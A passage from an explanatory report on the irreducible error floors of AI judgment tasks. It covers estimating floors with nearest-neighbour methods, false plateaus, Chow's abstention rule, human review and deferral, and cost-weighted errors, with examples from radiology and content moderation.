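2. Convert every case into numbers with many different embeddings. Renggli and colleagues used more than 15 for images and more than 15 for text, most of them from publicly available neural networks.
3. For each embedding, label every test case with the label of its nearest training case, and count the errors.
4. Convert each error rate $E$ into a lower limit on the floor with the Cover–Hart inequality, which for $C$ possible answers gives

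$$\hat R=\frac{E}{1+\sqrt{1-\frac{C}{C-1}E}}$$

5. Take the smallest of these limits. If it is no higher than the error that the target allows, return "realistic".

Taking the smallest value makes sense because lossy embeddings and limited archives both raise an estimate, and only the Cover–Hart formula lowers it. Renggli and colleagues prove that if the increases outweigh the decrease for every embedding, all the estimates lie above the true floor, so the smallest is the closest. Otherwise, Snoopy can underestimate the floor, by as much as half when there are two possible answers.

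In the example with the 6% tolerance, if the nearest-case rule has an error rate of 10%, Snoopy's estimate is 5.3%. Snoopy would then classify the target of 94% accuracy as "realistic", although the floor could be as high as 10%.

Renggli and colleagues advise users to trust a "realistic" verdict but to be more careful with an "unrealistic" one, which may result from too little data or poor embeddings. Their experiments support this advice, but mostly under favourable conditions. They randomly replaced 20% or 40% of the labels in six standard image and text collections. In a clean collection, this makes every case about equally uncertain, so the Cover–Hart lower limit is exact. The limit is too low for most judgment tasks, where uncertainty varies from case to case.

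The researchers also tested Snoopy on versions of two photograph collections with real labelling mistakes in 9% to 40% of cases. Its estimates fell between the theoretical limits and beat those of the simpler methods, but the limits were far apart. An organisation deciding on a hospital system should therefore take a "realistic" result to mean only that the target has not been ruled out.

Snoopy is useful partly because it takes little computing time. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, it took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor. Training a good network once on the same processor took almost 10 hours, and the network's developers had suggested trying 56 settings. Snoopy took 8.5 hours on the largest text collection.

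Renggli and colleagues simulated a team that has a noisy dataset and a target accuracy. In one version, the team trains an expensive model, finds it falls short, corrects some labels and trains again. In the other, it corrects 1% of the labels at a time, runs Snoopy after each round, and trains the expensive model once Snoopy returns "realistic". Snoopy can repeat its check in a fraction of a millisecond, because correcting a label doesn't change which case is nearest. The team spent much less in the second version when labels cost a fifth of a cent each. When they cost two cents, it saved mainly by not correcting more labels than necessary.

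A radiologist's reading costs far more than two cents, so a hospital would mainly gain from knowing when to stop relabelling. The simulated team also restored the original label every time, whereas a second radiologist would not always give the right answer.

Snoopy also estimates how many more cases would bring the error down to the target, by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The line keeps falling toward zero, so it predicts that enough data can meet any target. For one target on CIFAR-100, the estimate was fewer than 10,000 extra photographs, which is plausible beside the 50,000 available. For two targets that allowed no error beyond the artificial noise, the estimates were more than 16 million and 84 million. Renggli and colleagues rightly treat such large estimates as a sign that the target is out of reach.

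An "unrealistic" verdict can also expire, so an organisation that shelved a project because of one should repeat the check when better embeddings appear.

### Plateaus that only look like floors

A system's error rate can stop falling for reasons unrelated to the error floor, such as the model giving different answers to the same question on different tries.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on each of four tries. These models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

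The questions contain the information needed to answer them, and people agree on the answers, so the floor is close to zero and almost all the errors are reducible. But repeating the question would remove only some of them, because the mistakes cluster in particular questions. If a model made mistakes at random on 3% of its answers, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of groups, but the actual figure is 85.8%.

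Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A film-reading program could level off for the same reason, well above what the films allow. (The scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed.)

Inconsistency adds error even when the cases are truly ambiguous. Suppose a program computes the exact posterior for every film in the fracture clinic but draws its answer at random with those probabilities, so that it reports a fracture on 85% of tries when the posterior is 0.85. Its error rate is 11.4%, against a floor of 8.2%. The clinic could remove the extra 3.2 points without a new model by running the program many times on each film and taking the most common answer. But if the program gets a film wrong on most tries, taking the most common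 answer makes it wrong nearly every time.

Newer models aren't automatically more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years on two sets of multi-step tasks and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Their reliability score also includes whether a model takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which matters little to a law firm that only wants the right code on a document.

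Outcome consistency is the part that matters for judgment tasks. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of its tries at a task, its score for that task is $(2p-1)^2$, and the final score is the average over tasks. A model that succeeds on four of five tries scores 0.36. A model that fails every time scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

Flawed labels can also produce a false plateau, for example when 5% of the recorded answers in a task with two possible answers are wrong at random.

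| True error | Error measured against the records |
|---|---|
| 8% | 12.2% |
| 6% | 10.4% |
| 4% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 5.9% |

A program with a true error of 6% already meets the tolerance but appears to miss it by more than 4 points. The organisation would keep waiting until a model had a true error of about 1%. Before concluding that progress has stalled, it should have someone senior rejudge a sample of cases without seeing either answer.

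### Objections to the test

Some estimated floors have turned out to be higher than an existing model's error rate, as happened with CIFAR-10. No model had beaten the true floor in these cases, so either the estimate was too high or the model and the estimate used different labels. Such cases may lead a sceptic to doubt that an estimate should stop a project.

Nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too high and estimates from a few labellers too low, so an organisation that has both can use them to check each other. It should also lower its estimate when any system does better on the same reference standard, but only after checking that the system was not trained on the test cases. Ushio and colleagues point out that a score close to or beyond the estimated limit may be a sign of such training.

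New inputs lower the floor, and they are often the best reason to expect improvement. But general progress in models doesn't supply a missing CT scan or the age of an account under moderation review. A plan that depends on such information should name it, include the cost of obtaining it, and use the floor for the larger set of inputs. Better models do help when they can use material that older ones had to ignore, such as a patient's full record alongside the image.

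The gain from extra inputs can also run out quickly. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, examined which records help a German employment office identify jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. They sorted the records into five groups and added one group at a time. Most of the improvement came from records of jobseekers' past dealings with the agency, and the other four groups added little.

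The staff's error rate may be a better comparison than the tolerable level. If the staff get 15% of cases wrong, a system that gets 12% wrong is already an improvement, and the case for deploying it doesn't depend on a forecast of better models. If the staff get 9% wrong and the floor is 8%, the system will never reach a tolerable level of 6%, but it might still become slightly better than the staff.

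A comparison between a program and a human expert has to score both on the same cases and against the same standard. In the fracture clinic, a program with a 12% error rate measured against one reader is almost as good on this measure as a second radiologist, who would disagree with that reader on 11.4% of films. Average error rates also don't show how the mistakes are distributed. Ten readers make partly different mistakes, while one program used at ten hospitals makes the same mistake on the same kind of film in all of them.

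Meta's plan for content moderation counts on better AI, but makes deployment conditional on the AI outperforming current methods. In March 2026, the company announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Social Media Today quotes Meta's promise to deploy the new systems over the next few years, once they "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement".

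Meta reports good early results. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports that the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation content as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The value of these figures depends on who decided what counted as a mistake, which the article does not explain. Meta also says that people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled.

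Mistakes can also fall for reasons other than better models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) links a continuing fall in enforcement mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". The company had also taken steps in January to allow more speech. Both changes affect which posts the systems judge or which posts break the rules, so they can lower the error rate, and even the floor, while the models stay the same.

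Delaying deployment leads to more errors when the system is already better than the present arrangement. If staff get 15% of 100,000 cases a year wrong and the system would get 12% wrong, each year of waiting adds 3,000 errors. If the staff get only 9% wrong, deploying early adds 3,000 errors a year until the system catches up, which it will never do if the floor is 10%. An organisation that needs time to learn how to use AI has a good reason to run the system alongside the staff, but not to let the system decide.

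### What else the money could buy

Even a plan that passes the tolerance test may be a poor use of money if something other than accuracy limits the results. Juan Carlos Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) introduced the prediction-access ratio, which compares the benefit of serving slightly more people with the benefit of slightly better predictions about whom to serve. If the ratio is 3, expanding the service is the better use of money unless it costs more than three times as much as improving the predictions.

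Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, applied the ratio to programmes that look for the people most at risk, and measured the share of those people whom a programme finds. In a mathematical model with bell-shaped distributions, better prediction has the largest effect when predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. In between, expanding the programme usually does more good than improving prediction. The ratio is at least 1 when predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, 3% to 50% of the population are at risk, and the programme has no more places than there are people at risk.

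They then tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their program explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. If the office could interview the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk, it would reach 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for more than a year, and if it could interview the top 25%, it would reach 56%.

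A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer cases than the complex program. Such a small gap between such different programs suggests that the records hold little more information for a better model to extract, though nobody estimated the error floor. Interviewing more people helps even if the records don't improve.

These results apply where a false alarm does little harm, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume. An unnecessary interview takes an hour, but marking more documents "responsive" can hand confidential material to an opponent, and removing more posts silences people who broke no rule. In those tasks, expanding access has to mean that people check more cases, not that the program flags more.

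The balance also depends on the goal. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulates cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, using a survey of 4,694 households. A short interview that helps predict whether a household is poor costs about $13, and a payment is $100. The simulation starts from a programme that has interviewed 20% of households and can pay 5%.

If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, that balance between interviews and payments is about right. If payments to poorer households count for more, the programme should interview more households and pay fewer. Both calculations used the same data and costs.

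Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also cite field studies that differ on how much individual targeting helps. A system that warned Wisconsin schools about pupils at risk of dropping out could have delivered much of its value without predictions about individual pupils. In a study of eviction prevention, outreach to individually chosen households did much better than outreach to whole neighbourhoods.

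In legal review of the opioid documents, too, aiR's large lead in recall over the older tool disappeared once first-level reviewers made the final decisions on both tools' results. A firm with such reviewers would gain more from retraining them, or from letting an expert make the final decisions, than from buying a better model.

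## Handling the cases no model can settle

Even the best possible model makes irreducible errors, so an organisation has to decide how to handle the cases that cause them. One option is abstention, in which the system declines to judge a case and passes it on, usually to a person. How much this helps depends on how the uncertainty is spread across cases.

Two tasks can have the same error floor of 10% but spread it differently across cases. In the concentrated task, a quarter of the cases are 60/40, meaning the best answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the rest are certain. In the even task, every case is 90/10.

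| Share of cases the system answers | Error on answered cases, concentrated task | Error on answered cases, even task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 75% | 0% | 10% |

In the concentrated task, passing on the doubtful quarter of cases removes every error from the system's answers. In the even task, the cases the system passes on are no harder than the ones it keeps, so the error rate on the rest does not fall. For that task, the organisation would have to change the inputs or the rules for all cases, or plan for one wrong answer in ten.

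If the correct answer is whatever a reader would say, two readings per case help distinguish the tasks, because two readers disagree on 12% of cases in the concentrated task and 18% in the even one.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out the best way to abstain in 1957 and analysed the trade-off in a 1970 paper that Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Let $d$ be the cost of passing a case on, as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the system answers, its expected cost is the chance that its best answer is wrong. It should therefore abstain when

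$$1-\max_y P(y\mid x) > d$$

Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a review that settles the case costs $200, so $d$ is 0.2. In the concentrated task, the system should send the 60/40 cases to review, which lowers the cost per 100 cases from $10,000 to $5,000. In the even task, every case has a 10% risk of error, which is below 20%, so the system should answer them all. If a review cost only $50, the system would have to send every case in the even task to review, and the organisation would have no use for it.

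The rule gives the lowest error for any given share of abstentions, so varying $d$ traces the best possible curve of error against share of cases answered. The fracture clinic's curve has three points, not counting the point for abstaining on every case.

| Relative cost of passing on | Films answered | Error on answered films |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.45 | 100% | 8.2% |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | 90% | 4.1% |
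| 0.01 to 0.15 | 70% | 1.0% |

When the clinic abstains on the first tenth of films, it avoids 45 errors per 100 films set aside, but abstaining on the next fifth avoids only 15 per 100. Chow proved that this rate always equals the abstention threshold, which falls as the clinic abstains more, so each further abstention helps less. Abstention can also make a plan that fails the tolerance test workable. A clinic that can tolerate a 6% error rate could never reach it on all films but could on 90% of them.

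Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate without knowing any correct answers, using the share of cases that the rule declines to decide at each threshold. In the clinic, $0.45\times10\%+0.15\times20\%+0.01\times70\%$ gives the 8.2% floor. The method requires exact posteriors. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell, in a paper from the same collection, found that it underestimates the actual error when the analyst estimates the distributions from data.

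### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Let $p$ be the posterior probability of a fracture, and let $c_m$, $c_f$ and $c_r$ be the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review. Answering "no fracture" costs $p\,c_m$ on average, and answering "fracture" costs $(1-p)\,c_f$. The program should abstain when both exceed the cost of a review, which happens when

$$\frac{c_r}{c_m}<p<1-\frac{c_r}{c_f}$$

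Suppose a miss costs $1,000, a false alarm $200 and a review $50. The program should answer "no fracture" when the chance of a fracture is below 5%, answer "fracture" when it is above 75%, and send every film in between to a reviewer. A film with a 10% chance goes to a reviewer because answering "no fracture" would cost $100 on average. A film with an 80% chance does not, because answering "fracture" would cost only $40 on average, even though that answer would be wrong twice as often as "no fracture" on the first film. If a review cost more than about $167, no film would be worth reviewing.

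Few organisations know these costs precisely. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative that limits the share of abstentions separately for positive and negative cases.

### What the rule needs from the probabilities

Chow's rule requires knowing only whether each posterior is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if $d$ is 0.2 and the posterior is known to be above 0.8, its exact value, such as 0.88 or 0.96, does not matter.

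Errors in the reported probabilities matter when they move a case across the threshold. Suppose $d$ is 0.1 and a program reports 0.95 for the clinic's films when the posterior is 0.85. The program answers these films, but it should pass them on because its answers are wrong 15% of the time. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each class do better.

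Recalibrating the probabilities can fix this kind of mistake only if the program ranks the films in the right order. Suppose the clinic can review only 10% of its films, and the program is less sure about the 0.85 group than about the 0.55 group. It sends half of the 0.85 group for review instead of films from the 0.55 group, and the error on the remaining films is 7.4% instead of 4.1%. A recalibration that preserves the program's order would send exactly the same films.

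Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested recalibration and model averaging on photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the curve of accuracy against the share of cases answered. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can change how answers rank by confidence, improved the curve most.

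Rabanser and Papernot compare systems with an ideal that answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. By that standard, the clinic's best program, which is right on 91.8% of films, should answer 91.8% of them without a mistake. No program that uses only the film can do that, because it can't identify which films in the 0.55 group it has got wrong. Rabanser and Papernot therefore count the error floor on the answered cases as one of five sources of the gap between a real system and the ideal. The others are a weak model, ranking the cases in the wrong order, a small test sample, and problems such as imperfect training or a change in the data.

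A change in the data can make abstention fail when an organisation is relying on it. In tests on images, abstention became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones as the test images differed more from the training images. One test used cancer images from a different hospital system.

### What a human reviewer adds

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to passing a case on to a reviewer, which works if the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make mistakes, the cost has to include those too. The example below uses the clinic's 0.55 group to show how much this matters, with invented review costs and an error cost of 1.

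| Who decides | Chance of error | Cost of the review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program, from the film | 45% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Reviewer, from the same film | at least 45% | 0.05 | at least 0.50 |
| Reviewer who orders a CT scan | 9.9% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A reviewer who sees only the same film as the model faces the same error floor, so the clinic pays for a review that doesn't reduce errors. Getting more information can lower that floor. In content moderation, that could mean reading the whole discussion or asking the author what a joke meant. Reviewers therefore need time and permission to find things out.

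Reviewers who see only the input the model saw can still correct its reducible errors, but these errors often fall outside the ambiguous cases. In the study by Elangovan and colleagues, radiologists beat Gemini 3 at finding support devices by 26 points on films where the reference panel was unanimous, but by only 5 points where it had split three to two. Sending radiologists only the films that split the panel would give them the cases where they improve on the model least.

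The system's score should also include the results of human review. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers AI agents in companies, evaluates human review as part of the deployed system instead of letting the system hand off cases without penalty. Suppose a system answers 75% of cases with a 2% error rate, and reviewers get 30% of the rest wrong. The organisation's overall error rate is then 9%.

### Learned hand-offs between model and expert

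The more ambitious approach, called learning to defer, trains a program on past cases to predict when the expert is more likely to be right than the model, instead of looking only at the model's confidence. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a related idea to content moderation, using a second model to predict from a language model's output whether to trust the language model's decision or pay for a human review.

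A Dutch study of breast screening used a simpler rule, in which the program decided alone when it was certain and two radiologists read the other mammograms as usual. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past examinations, half to set the thresholds and half to test the result.

| | Two radiologists | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
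| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 62% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The hand-off saved labour but did not reduce errors, as one would expect when the radiologists see the same images as the program. The difference in cancers found was about two women in the test half. The program's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the uncertain group, and they might gain more from a different kind of scan than from two more readings of the same mammogram. The results are retrospective, so they don't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every case they saw was doubtful.

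People can add a lot when the errors are reducible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and two AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz-style questions correctly. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and the better AI on each question, chosen with hindsight, got about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from what both systems had proposed, and some people gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion.

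The most accurate model doesn't always produce the most accurate human–AI team. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combined specialist models that were each less accurate than a standard model, but the resulting human–AI team was more accurate. The paper used a statistical model of human behaviour to determine when the person would follow the AI, so the result still needs testing with real people.

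Experts' reliability also changes, and their time is limited. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adjusts which cases go to an expert as that expert's reliability changes, for example through fatigue. Its tests used simulated experts, and it warns that employers could misuse the records to monitor individual workers. The program also takes over more cases when it rates the expert as less reliable, which is dangerous if the program itself is wrong.

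*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with limited review capacity in a setting where the system learns the correct answer only after a review. An organisation in that position never finds out about its system's confident mistakes, so it should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases the system would have answered alone.

### Costs that differ from case to case

In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), Chow's rule has a separate cost for referring each case to a reviewer. A 300-page contract costs more to review than a short email, so the system should require more uncertainty before it refers the contract.

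The penalty for a mistake can also vary from case to case. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) calculate it from the annotators' votes. They add one vote to each side and take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two. If ten of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the penalty for a mistake is 2.40, and if six of ten do, it is 0.34. A program's score is the total penalty for its mistakes divided by the penalty for getting every case wrong.

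On Jigsaw's collection of online comments, a simple program had an error rate of 5.3% but a cost-weighted error of 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on contested comments. The gap was smaller for turkeys with visible injuries (6.7% and 4.2%). For high blood pressure, where the cost was the distance from the diagnostic threshold, the figures were 21.7% and 14.8%.

The 1.8% error is less impressive than it looks because toxic comments are rare and often contested, so a program that never flagged anything would score about 3%. That estimate comes from a training method that made a program flag almost every comment, which gave it a cost-weighted error of 97%, and the errors from always flagging and never flagging add up to 100%.

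The cost-weighted error is closely related to reducible error. Kang and Mussmann also tried using the margin of the vote as the cost, which is 20 points for a six-to-four split. Contradicting that majority raises the chance of disagreeing with a random annotator from 40% to 60%, so the 20 points are the avoidable part of the mistake. The program scored 1.6% with this version, so its reducible error against a random annotator was at most about 1.6 points. The rest of its disagreement with annotators came from the floor.

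A vote margin measures how defensible a mistake is, not how much harm it does. A missed fracture harms the patient just as much if the radiologists were split. Cost-weighted error is useful for judging a model, but the decision to pass a case on should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

Kang and Mussmann also found that weighting training cases by how serious an error would be helped inconsistently and mostly by small amounts. They warn that treating errors on contested cases as less serious could excuse poor performance on cases that affect marginalised groups, if few annotators come from those groups. They recommend checking whether low agreement is concentrated in particular groups and reporting who the annotators were.

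### A lottery of mistakes

Even a small share of wrong records can create uncertainty for many individuals. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses a tenth of those cases. Only 1% of the records are wrong, but any of the 91% of patients who tested negative could have the disease.

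Nagaraj and colleagues call a prediction regretful if the records make it look right when it is wrong, or wrong when it is right. They took five medical datasets, treated the labels as correct, and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They then trained models on the faulty labels, some with a correction for the known error rate. These are the results for the corrected model that predicted deaths in a dataset of 20,334 patients.

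| Positive labels changed | True error | Regretful predictions | Predictions that look right but are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 19.1% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 5.8% |

The overall accuracy hardly changed, but the records became a much worse guide to which patients the program got wrong. With 40% of positive labels changed, an uncorrected program had a true error of 33.2% and the same 19.5% rate of regretful predictions. The rates match by definition, although Nagaraj and colleagues present this as a limit of the correction. With two possible answers, a prediction's apparent correctness differs from its real correctness exactly when the recorded label is wrong, whatever the program predicts. The last column is more informative, because the correction reduced the predictions counted there from 17.3% to 5.8%.

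Their method for estimating who is at risk works as follows:

1. Use the noise rate to calculate how likely each recorded label is to be wrong.
2. Draw a plausible set of wrong labels at random, and discard the draw if it contains far more or far fewer than expected.
3. Correct those labels and train a program on the result.
4. Repeat until there are 100 programs.
5. For each patient, count how often the program's prediction differs from the label in that draw.

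The clinic should not rely on the prediction for a patient with a high count. On a shock dataset with 20% of positive labels changed, the team let the program abstain on 40% of new patients. Choosing those patients by this count instead of the program's own probabilities reduced the error on the remaining patients by 6.6%.

The method needs the right noise rate, which the experimenters knew because they had created the noise. Like Dawid and Skene's model, it assumes that each case has one true label, so it treats honest minority opinions as mistakes.

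### Ambiguity that more information will not cure

Some cases stay ambiguous no matter how much the reviewer learns. Kang and Mussmann cite a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people given more context still disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another. An organisation has to decide how to treat disagreement in such cases.

When a type of case keeps coming up, the best remedy is to sharpen the rule. If the divided law office sends each of its 1,000 calendar entries to a single reviewer, two identical entries will get different answers 32% of the time. Adding one line to the instructions would settle them all without changing anyone's opinion.

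**Giving someone authority to decide** suits unusual cases that no rule anticipated. That person's answer then counts as correct, as the senior lawyers' answers did at TREC, so the floor shrinks to the person's own inconsistency. In content moderation, Villate-Castillo and colleagues would leave the final judgment to people who know the policy. When a medical disagreement is about which risk to accept rather than what an image shows, the patient may be the best authority.

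One option is to report how the readers split. A doctor who hears that six out of ten readers see a fracture can splint the arm and repeat the X-ray a week later, but one who hears only "fracture" or "no fracture" may not realize that the case calls for this. Reporting the split only helps if the recipient has more than two choices, and it requires several opinions per case. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators, but even with 15, a 60% share has a standard error of about 13 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a contested case from a unanimous one, but not a 60/40 case from a 50/50 one.

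**Appeals** can help even where abstention is useless, as in the even task, because the person affected may know something the system does not. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. If half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 5% of the others, reviewers receive 95 cases, and more than half of those are mistakes. A random sample of 95 decisions would contain nine or ten mistakes. Appeals work when people can recognise a mistake, as someone whose joke was wrongly removed can. A woman whose mammogram was wrongly read as clear has no reason to appeal, so screening programmes have to rely on repeat appointments and on telling women which symptoms should bring them back sooner.
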